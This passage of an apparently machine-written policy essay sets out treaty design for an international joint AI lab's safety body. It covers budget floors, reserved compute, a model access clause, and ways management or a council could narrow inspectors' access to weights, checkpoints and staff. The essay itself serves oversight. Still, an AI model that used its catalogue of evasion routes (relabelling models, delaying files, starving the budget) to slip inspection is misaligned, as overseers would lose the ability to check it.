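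A temporary cash shortage can also become a permanent cut, because a budget committee can more easily abolish a post that managers have left unfilled. ISHR reports that states removed 117 posts from the UN human rights office's budget for 2026, nearly all of which were empty because of a hiring freeze.

In November 2026 a UN budget committee recommended cutting 7 of the 17 posts for 2027 at a new mechanism set up to collect evidence of crimes in Afghanistan. The committee wanted the mechanism to rely on other UN units for communications, security and administration, which Human Rights Watch's *UN Committee Proposes Drastic Cuts to Afghanistan Investigations* (2026) calls a risk to its independence. Member states had yet to decide. Sharing services to save money would be dangerous in a joint lab, because if the safety body used the lab's IT department, the administrators could see which files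 examiners were reading and warn the engineers.

The cash crisis affected the whole UN, so it doesn't prove that anyone set out to stop these investigations. Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026) reports that the Secretary-General's proposed budget for 2027 is $3.3 billion, a further 1.2 per cent below the 2026 budget. Human Rights Watch says that China and Russia have tried for years to cut human rights posts, but an inquiry can't proceed without staff, whatever the reason for the shortage. A joint lab's treaty should give the safety body the first claim on any cash that members pay in. If only half of a $10 billion budget arrived, a safety body with a $200 million budget could still be paid in full with 4 per cent of the cash received.

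### How a fixed budget shrinks

Suppose a joint lab spends $10 billion a year, of which its safety body receives $200 million, or 2 per cent. If the lab's spending doubles every year while the safety body's budget stays the same, the body's share falls to 0.25 per cent after three years.

| | Lab's spending | Safety body's budget | Share | Budget needed to stay at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $10 billion | $200 million | 2% | $200 million |
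| After one year | $20 billion | $200 million | 1% | $400 million |
| After two years | $40 billion | $200 million | 0.5% | $800 million |
| After three years | $80 billion | $200 million | 0.25% | $1.6 billion |

The safety body's share can fall without any budget cut. The Council could raise the body's budget by 25 per cent a year and truthfully call this generous. After three years the body would have about $390 million, but its share would still have fallen to just under 0.5 per cent. Doubling every year is fast, but Abecassis and colleagues expect the cost of a leading training run to grow even faster until 2028.

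A falling share matters only if the safety body's work grows with the lab. A design document takes about as long to read whether the model costs one billion dollars or eight, but tests that retrain a model take more computation as models get larger. Suppose such a test takes 10²³ operations and the safety body has 2,000 H100 chips running at half their maximum speed. The test takes about 28 hours, so examiners could do 21 during a twenty-five-day run. If a larger model means the test needs eight times as many operations, it takes more than nine days, and examiners have time for two.

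### Ways to protect the safety body's resources

The treaty could guarantee the safety body a minimum share of the lab's spending. Of the usual remedies, only this one makes the body's budget grow automatically with the lab's, but the amount depends a good deal on how the treaty defines spending. If members donate $5 billion worth of chips to a lab with a cash budget of $10 billion, a 2 per cent share is $300 million if the chips count as spending and $200 million if they don't. Basing the share on last year's accounts would also halve the body's budget if the lab's spending doubles every year. The treaty should count gifts and borrowed computers, use the current year's budget, and correct the figure when the accounts are ready. It should also set a minimum in dollars, because the body will still have old models to examine if the lab trains less.

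Money may not be enough to buy computing time if the lab's own projects have filled every machine. The safety body can't rent chips elsewhere, because that would mean taking the model weights out of the building. The treaty could therefore reserve a share of the lab's computing capacity, measured every day. With a yearly average, management could deliver most of the time in December, after the important runs had finished. Idle chips are expensive, so engineers should be free to use the reserved ones until examiners ask for them. The reserved chips should also be as good as those the lab uses for training, or examiners may get machines too old to run the newest models.

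Multi-year funding would have let the Procurement Task Force's investigators sign contracts for longer than a few months. But in a fast-growing lab, a sum fixed for several years produces the decline shown in the table, so the Council should instead guarantee a share of the lab's budget for several years.

The safety body should also send its budget proposal straight to the Council. The Director-General could comment on it but not change it. Otherwise members might see only the figure that management preferred, not the one the examiners had requested. This wouldn't prevent cuts, but it would let members see them. The Afghan case suggests that the rule should also cover any advisory committee, because such a committee can propose cuts before the vote.

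An endowment, a fund whose investment income pays for an institution, would free the safety body from annual budget votes. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, proposes an irrevocable endowment for a research institute of about fourteen scholars, to separate the funders from the research. He argues that government bodies are politically fragile, citing the US AI Safety Institute, which he says was dismantled and repurposed in less than two years. But his institute would cost only $12 million a year and would not need access to companies' models. If an endowment pays out 4 per cent a year, providing $200 million a year would require a fund of $5 billion, which is half of the lab's annual budget, and providing $1.6 billion a year would require $40 billion.

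| Remedy | Result after the lab's spending has doubled three times | How others could still weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Floor of 2% of spending | $1.6 billion | Keep spending off the lab's books |
| Reserved share of compute | The same share of a larger cluster | Offer old chips or inconvenient hours |
| Fixed multi-year funding | $200 million | Let the lab outgrow it |
| Direct budget proposal | Whatever the Council approves | Vote for less |
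| Endowment of $5 billion | About $200 million | Leave it to cover costs that it can't meet |

The treaty should combine the floor, the reserved compute and the direct proposal. A small endowment could usefully supplement them. At the same payout rate, $500 million would provide $20 million a year for lawyers and a core of senior examiners, who could keep working and bring a case if the Council stopped paying the rest.

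The 2 per cent figure is an illustration, and the negotiators would have to estimate the cost of the tests they expect before choosing a number. Since they will probably choose the wrong number, the one-way rule should cover the floor too, so that the Council can raise it easily but not lower it. The treaty should also stop the lab from charging the safety body for access. If management could bill examiners for every hour an engineer spent answering questions, it could take back much of the guaranteed money.

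### Accountability without budget cuts

Parliaments and boards control agencies partly by controlling their money. A safety body that can't lose its funding has less reason to drop useless tests, dismiss weak examiners or listen to engineers' complaints. With 2 per cent of $80 billion, it might also have more money than it could spend sensibly, because few people can examine frontier models.

Outside auditors can deal with much of this. They could check whether the safety body spent its money lawfully and whether the tests it paid for took place, then report to all twelve members. The UN's auditors reviewed the Procurement Task Force in a similar way. They found that it had worked professionally and within the UN's rules, but they also wanted stricter criteria for opening investigations. That gave member states a way to answer the critics without closing the unit. The funding ended anyway,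 so a good audit doesn't protect a body whose money depends on the next vote.

Financial auditors can count tests, but they may not be able to tell whether examiners chose the right model or missed an obvious danger. A few outside AI specialists with security clearance should review a sample of the technical work every couple of years. Neither the Director-General nor the safety body should choose the reviewers or edit their reports.

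The safety body could keep unspent money in a reserve of up to one year's budget and return the rest to the members. This would reduce the temptation to spend needlessly. But it should not have to return money it couldn't use because the lab withheld computers or delayed security clearances, since management could otherwise create the surplus itself.

If the auditors find waste, the Council could order better accounts or new purchasing rules. For serious misconduct, it could remove the head with the standing panel's agreement. But it should not be able to respond by cutting the budget below the floor unless it has the votes needed to narrow the right of access.

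## A worked draft tested against attempts to narrow access

In autumn 2026, two AI companies began letting outside examiners work in their offices. The companies' terms show what developers withhold when nobody can compel them to give access, which helps in deciding which of the joint lab's access rights most need the founding treaty's protection.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

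OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also committed to employee-like access in September. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four research groups. They may see checkpoints, source code and training data "based on what each evaluation needs", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But OpenAI can withhold information from one group, Apollo Research, for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and it chooses which staff Apollo may question, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The access is also temporary. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months under Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce's team will have six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment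 Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but finds that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

### Ten rights and their levels

The four placement questions, about who gains from narrowing a right, how fast its wording ages, whether it works without further rules and what a month's loss would cost, give this allocation for the twelve-member lab:

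| Right | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Founding treaty | Examiners need them to retrain a copy or study its internal workings |
| Checkpoints | Founding treaty | The authors of the lower rules gain from late or partial access |
| Training logs | Founding treaty | A finished model may give no sign of what happened in training |
| Unreleased internal models | Founding treaty | Management could otherwise avoid inspection by never releasing a model |
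| Evaluation tools | Founding treaty | Examiners can't trust a result if they can't check the test |
| Private interviews with staff | Founding treaty | Managers gain from choosing who speaks |
| Notice of new runs | Treaty for the duty, council regulation for the form | Examiners can't ask about a run they don't know of |
| Response times | Treaty for the maximum, council regulation for anything shorter | A late answer can miss a whole run |
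| Security clearance of inspectors | Council regulation, within a treaty limit | Secrecy grades change, but a new one must not shut out every examiner |
| File formats | Council regulation | Formats age within a few years |

The treaty has to name the weights because "access to models" could mean very little. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish black-box access, which is limited to questions and answers, from white-box access, which includes the model's internal workings. They report that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour). Deeper access makes theft easier, though they think on-site work can reduce that risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access, to material such as training data, source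 code and logs, and notes that developers still decide how much of each kind of access outsiders get.

The interview clause needs the word "private". Under Apollo's terms, if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, which appears to repost an NPR story. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues has a similar weakness, since it lets a researcher's home state oversee interviews to prevent misconduct. An engineer on loan from a ministry to the joint lab would probably say less with that ministry's official in the room.

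Notice of a new training run should never set a deadline after which the examiners' silence counts as approval. The draft treaty on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies requires states to report medium-sized runs within their jurisdiction in advance, but treats thirty days without a reply from the inspectors as approval unless they ask for more time. An understaffed safety body could therefore approve a run without reading the notice.

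Examiners also need time to use what they receive. Charnock and colleagues note that under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations, yet outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Twenty business days is four weeks, longer than the joint lab's 25-day training run, so the examiners have to start with the early checkpoints while training is still going on.

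### A model clause

The core of the treaty article could read:

> 1. The Safety Body may, on its own initiative, obtain, run, retrain and otherwise test every AI system that the Laboratory or its contractors create, hold or use, together with all weights, saved states, training records and evaluation tools, wherever they are.
> 2. It may question in private anyone who works on these systems.
> 3. The Laboratory shall notify the Safety Body before each training run starts and meet every request in usable form, immediately for training records and within 24 hours for anything else, whether or not regulations exist.
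> 4. Only the limits in Annex A apply, despite any other rule of the Laboratory.
> 5. The Council may widen these rights by regulation. Only an amendment that every Member State accepts may narrow them or extend Annex A.
> 6. Access continues during any dispute.

Each phrase is there to prevent a particular kind of narrowing:

- "On its own initiative" lets examiners start an inspection without a complaint, a vote or a manager's signature.
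- "Obtain, run, retrain and otherwise test" settles the argument over whether retraining counts as testing. "Otherwise" leaves room for methods that nobody has invented yet.
- "Every AI system" that the lab or its contractors "create, hold or use" provides coverage by default, so calling a model a research prototype changes nothing. It also covers retired models and systems the lab bought.
- "Saved states" will outlast the word "checkpoint", and "wherever they are" reaches a contractor's servers or a national computing centre.
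- "In private" keeps out managers and government officials. "Anyone who works on these systems" includes engineers whom the lab has moved to an outside firm.
- "Before each training run starts" gives examiners the chance to watch a run from its first day.
- "In usable form" means decrypted and with the software needed to open the file. The time limits cover the whole procedure, however many offices handle the request.
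- "Whether or not regulations exist" stops the Council from blocking access by leaving a regulation unfinished.
- "Only the limits in Annex A" makes the exceptions a closed list. It would contain the secure room for weights, delays for physical hazards, the small-run exemption, a member's own classified data, and an arbitrator's power to keep a secret closed until a ruling.
- "Notwithstanding any other rule of the Laboratory" stops a general security manual from overriding the clause. National law needs a separate promise from the host state.
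- Paragraph 5 is the one-way rule. It protects the annex as well, because a majority could otherwise leave the clause alone and lengthen the list of exceptions.
- "Access continues during any dispute" gives management a reason to want a quick ruling.

Neighbouring articles would have to set up the standing panel, define "narrowing", guarantee the safety body's budget and require the lab to keep its records.

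### Eight words that undo it

Suppose one delegation asks to amend paragraph 1 so that the safety body may obtain and test systems "in accordance with regulations adopted by the Council". The change looks harmless, since somebody has to write regulations anyway.

The lab's counsel could then argue that the treaty grants only what the regulations provide. If the Council later required a programme head to sign each request, counsel would call the signature part of the procedure that the treaty provided for. The safety body could cite paragraph 5, but counsel would answer that the right was always subject to regulations, so the new regulation does not narrow it. The restriction would then need only seven votes instead of all twelve. In the earlier model, where each member has an even chance of voting yes, that makes it about 1,600 times as likely to pass.

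The standing panel might reject this argument, because the inserted words contradict "whether or not regulations exist" and most of paragraph 4. But a drafter shouldn't let the treaty's main right depend on which of two contradictory phrases the panel chooses. If a delegation insists on mentioning regulations, a separate sentence is safer: "Regulations may specify how the Laboratory meets these duties but may not limit, delay or attach conditions to access."

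A single adjective can do similar damage. The EU code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means, and Charnock and colleagues suggest three levels that might satisfy it, ranging from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. A joint lab that promised "appropriate access" could therefore give examiners only a chat window and claim to have kept its promise. "Agreed access", a phrase Mother Jones quotes from OpenAI's terms for METR, would be no better in a treaty, because the lab could refuse to agree.

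### Three layouts and six events

Three possible layouts contain the same clause, budget floor and standing panel but put them at different levels. In the all-treaty layout, the treaty also fixes every detail, including file formats, and the Council can't add anything by regulation. In the treaty-core layout, the treaty contains the clause and its safeguards, and regulations set the details. In the secondary-rules layout, the treaty only creates the safety body, and regulations contain everything else. Seven members can change any of those regulations, even a provision that prohibits changes.

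The durations in the table are assumptions: two years to amend and ratify the treaty, thirty days to adopt a regulation and ten days for the panel to rule.

| Event | Layout | Who must agree to the change | Assumed time | Who can object | Access meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A majority wants fewer inspections | All-treaty and treaty-core | All twelve members | 2 years | Any member can block it | Continues |
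| | Secondary-rules | Seven members | 30 days | Outvoted members can protest | Continues until the new regulation |
| The Director-General demands prior approval | All-treaty and treaty-core | The panel | 10 days | The safety body or any member | Continues |
| | Secondary-rules | The panel, or seven members who change the rule | 10 or 30 days | The same, until the rule changes | Continues until the rule changes |
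| A manager relabels a model | All-treaty and treaty-core | The panel | 10 days | The safety body or any member | Continues, if examiners know of the model |
| | Secondary-rules | The panel, or seven members who change the definition | 10 or 30 days | The same, until the definition changes | Continues until the definition changes |
| The Council freezes the budget below the floor | All-treaty and treaty-core | All twelve members | 2 years | Any member can block it; the safety body can go to the panel | Continues with the guaranteed share |
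| | Secondary-rules | Seven members | 30 days | Outvoted members can protest | Continues on paper, with fewer tests |
| Legal counsel reads the clause narrowly | All-treaty and treaty-core | The panel | 10 days | The safety body or any member | Continues |
| | Secondary-rules | The panel, or seven members who adopt the reading | 10 or 30 days | The same, until the Council adopts it | Continues until the Council adopts it |
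| A new training method calls for wider access | All-treaty | All twelve members | 2 years | Any member can block it | Old access continues; new material stays closed |
| | Treaty-core | Seven members | 30 days | Outvoted members can protest | As above, unless an urgent extension applies |
| | Secondary-rules | Seven members | 30 days | Outvoted members can protest | Old access continues; new material stays closed |

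The treaty-core layout does as well as the all-treaty one in the first five events and is much faster in the sixth. In that event, the lab's models start learning from customers after release, and examiners need records that only the customers hold. The lab could require customers to hand over those records as a condition of supply. Under the all-treaty layout, the lab would complete 29 training runs of 25 days each before the amendment took effect, assuming all twelve members agreed. The treaty-core layout's thirty days is still longer than one run, so the treaty core should also let the head of the safety body urgently demand unlisted material.

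In the secondary-rules layout, seven members can undo a panel ruling that favors the safety body. If the panel strikes down the Director-General's demand for prior approval on the tenth day, those members can write the same demand into the regulation by the thirtieth. They could also abolish the panel.

A frozen budget weakens examinations even when the legal right of access is unchanged. After the July attack on Hugging Face, three researchers investigated OpenAI, with six days on site. Mother Jones quotes them as admitting that they had so much material they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. Examiners with full legal access but too few colleagues would face much the same problem.

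Governments could agree on the secondary-rules layout sooner, and a friendly majority could correct mistakes within weeks. Terms without a treaty behind them sometimes improve quickly. In October, according to NDTV, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Days later, Anthropic announced that it could not veto METR's findings. But OpenAI's offer shrank just as easily between September and November, and METR had no text to enforce in either case.

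### Where the treaty core still fails

However the treaty is drafted, the twelve members can abolish the safety body's access if they all agree, because the states that made a treaty can also change it together. The model underestimates the chance of this because it treats their votes as independent. If an outside competitor overtook the lab, all twelve finance ministries would come under the same pressure at the same time. The treaty can at least require six months between the proposal and the vote, and a published opinion from the safety body, so that parliaments learn of the change before the vote.

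The host state is harder to deal with, because it controls the electricity, the visas and the police. It might give a year's notice of withdrawal and promise to respect the examiners' access in the meantime, then seal the building on the first day. Governments already treat AI models on their territory as their own to control. When Washington asked in September for new models to be held back from British testers, the explanation was "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). That month, Britain's AI Security Institute wrote that Anthropic had made clear no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

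Scher and colleagues discuss some physical safeguards against withdrawal that a joint lab could adapt, although their own draft omits them. Chips could carry locks that stop them working unless several governments keep renewing a licence, or key machines could be kept in third countries. If the joint lab's chips needed a licence from eight members every month, a host that seized them would soon be unable to use them. However, any five members could then shut down the lab by refusing to renew. A more modest measure is to keep sealed copies of checkpoints and logs in a second member state, where examiners could go on working. But the examiners could not see anything the host trained after the seizure, and the copies would give thieves a second target.

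Even while every state remains a member, the Director-General may ignore the panel's order to open a file. The Council could dismiss the Director-General, but a majority may prefer to keep the file closed. Legal rights eventually depend on some government's willingness to accept the burden of enforcing them. Scher and colleagues recall two precedents from arms control: sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Iraq's defiance of inspectors ended in a bombing campaign in 1998.

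A lab can make disobedience harder to carry out and to hide. If the computer system opens files automatically when examiners register a request, anyone who wants to keep them out has to disable it, which leaves a trace. Staff who know of a hidden system also need protection. The MIRI draft protects employees and contractors who report violations, voids confidentiality agreements that would silence them, and obliges states to offer them asylum. A joint lab could copy the first two directly. Asylum may matter more than it seems, since an engineer who exposes her own government's project could face retaliation when she returns home.

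### A checklist for judging a draft

1. Does the treaty itself state what examiners may obtain? If it refers to regulations for the scope of the right, the Council can empty it.
2. Does the right cover everything the lab runs, with a closed list of exceptions?
3. Would examiners get the file if nobody at the lab replied to their request?
4. How many votes does it take to narrow access, and can fewer votes change the amendment rule, the definitions or the annexes?
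5. Who decides whether a change narrows access? The answer should not be the majority that proposed it.
6. What happens on each date in the text if the Council does nothing? Access should continue by default.
7. Can the safety body bring a case in its own name, and does it keep its access until the ruling?
8. Do its money and computing time grow with the lab?
9. Who acts as head when the post is empty, and who fills it if the Council doesn't?
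10. Can management edit the safety body's reports? Anthropic's terms with METR are a reasonable minimum: the company may require narrow redactions, and METR may question them in public.
11. Must the lab keep checkpoints and logs long enough for someone to examine them?
12. Could examiners continue anywhere if the host state locked the building?

A bad answer to the first question is usually reason enough to send a draft back, but weak answers to the later questions may be tolerable if the Council can improve them afterwards by simple majority.

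### Early signs in a working lab

Access may shrink gradually even under a good treaty, so the safety body should send a few figures to all twelve members every quarter. Each figure could have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | What to count | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rising refusals | Requests refused, delayed or limited, as a share of the total | Examiners are asking for more sensitive material |
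| Fewer requests | Requests per training run | The lab is running safer projects |
| Slower answers | Median and longest time until a usable file arrives | Files have grown |
| Growing exemptions | Exempt runs' share of all computation | Engineers are doing more small experiments |
| Overdue appointments | Days that senior posts, panel seats and clearances have been pending | Few people are qualified |
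| Accompanied interviews | Share of interviews with a manager present | Nervous staff asked for company |
| Undeclared work | Computation that the lab's declarations don't explain | Poor record-keeping |

Apollo Research negotiated the right to explain publicly the conditions and limitations of its work at OpenAI, and METR says its report on Anthropic will describe the limits of its access. The safety body should disclose the conditions and limits of its work in every report, so that readers can tell whether an inspection found no problems or was incomplete.

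A rise in refusals over one quarter is weak evidence that the lab is narrowing access. If the lab refuses 3 of 100 requests in spring and 9 of 100 in summer, a jump at least that lopsided would occur by chance about 7 per cent of the time even if nothing had changed. A third quarter at the summer level would be stronger evidence. Falling refusals can also mislead, because examiners who expect to be refused may stop asking. If both refusals and requests fall while the lab trains more models, a Council member should ask the examiners privately what they have stopped requesting.
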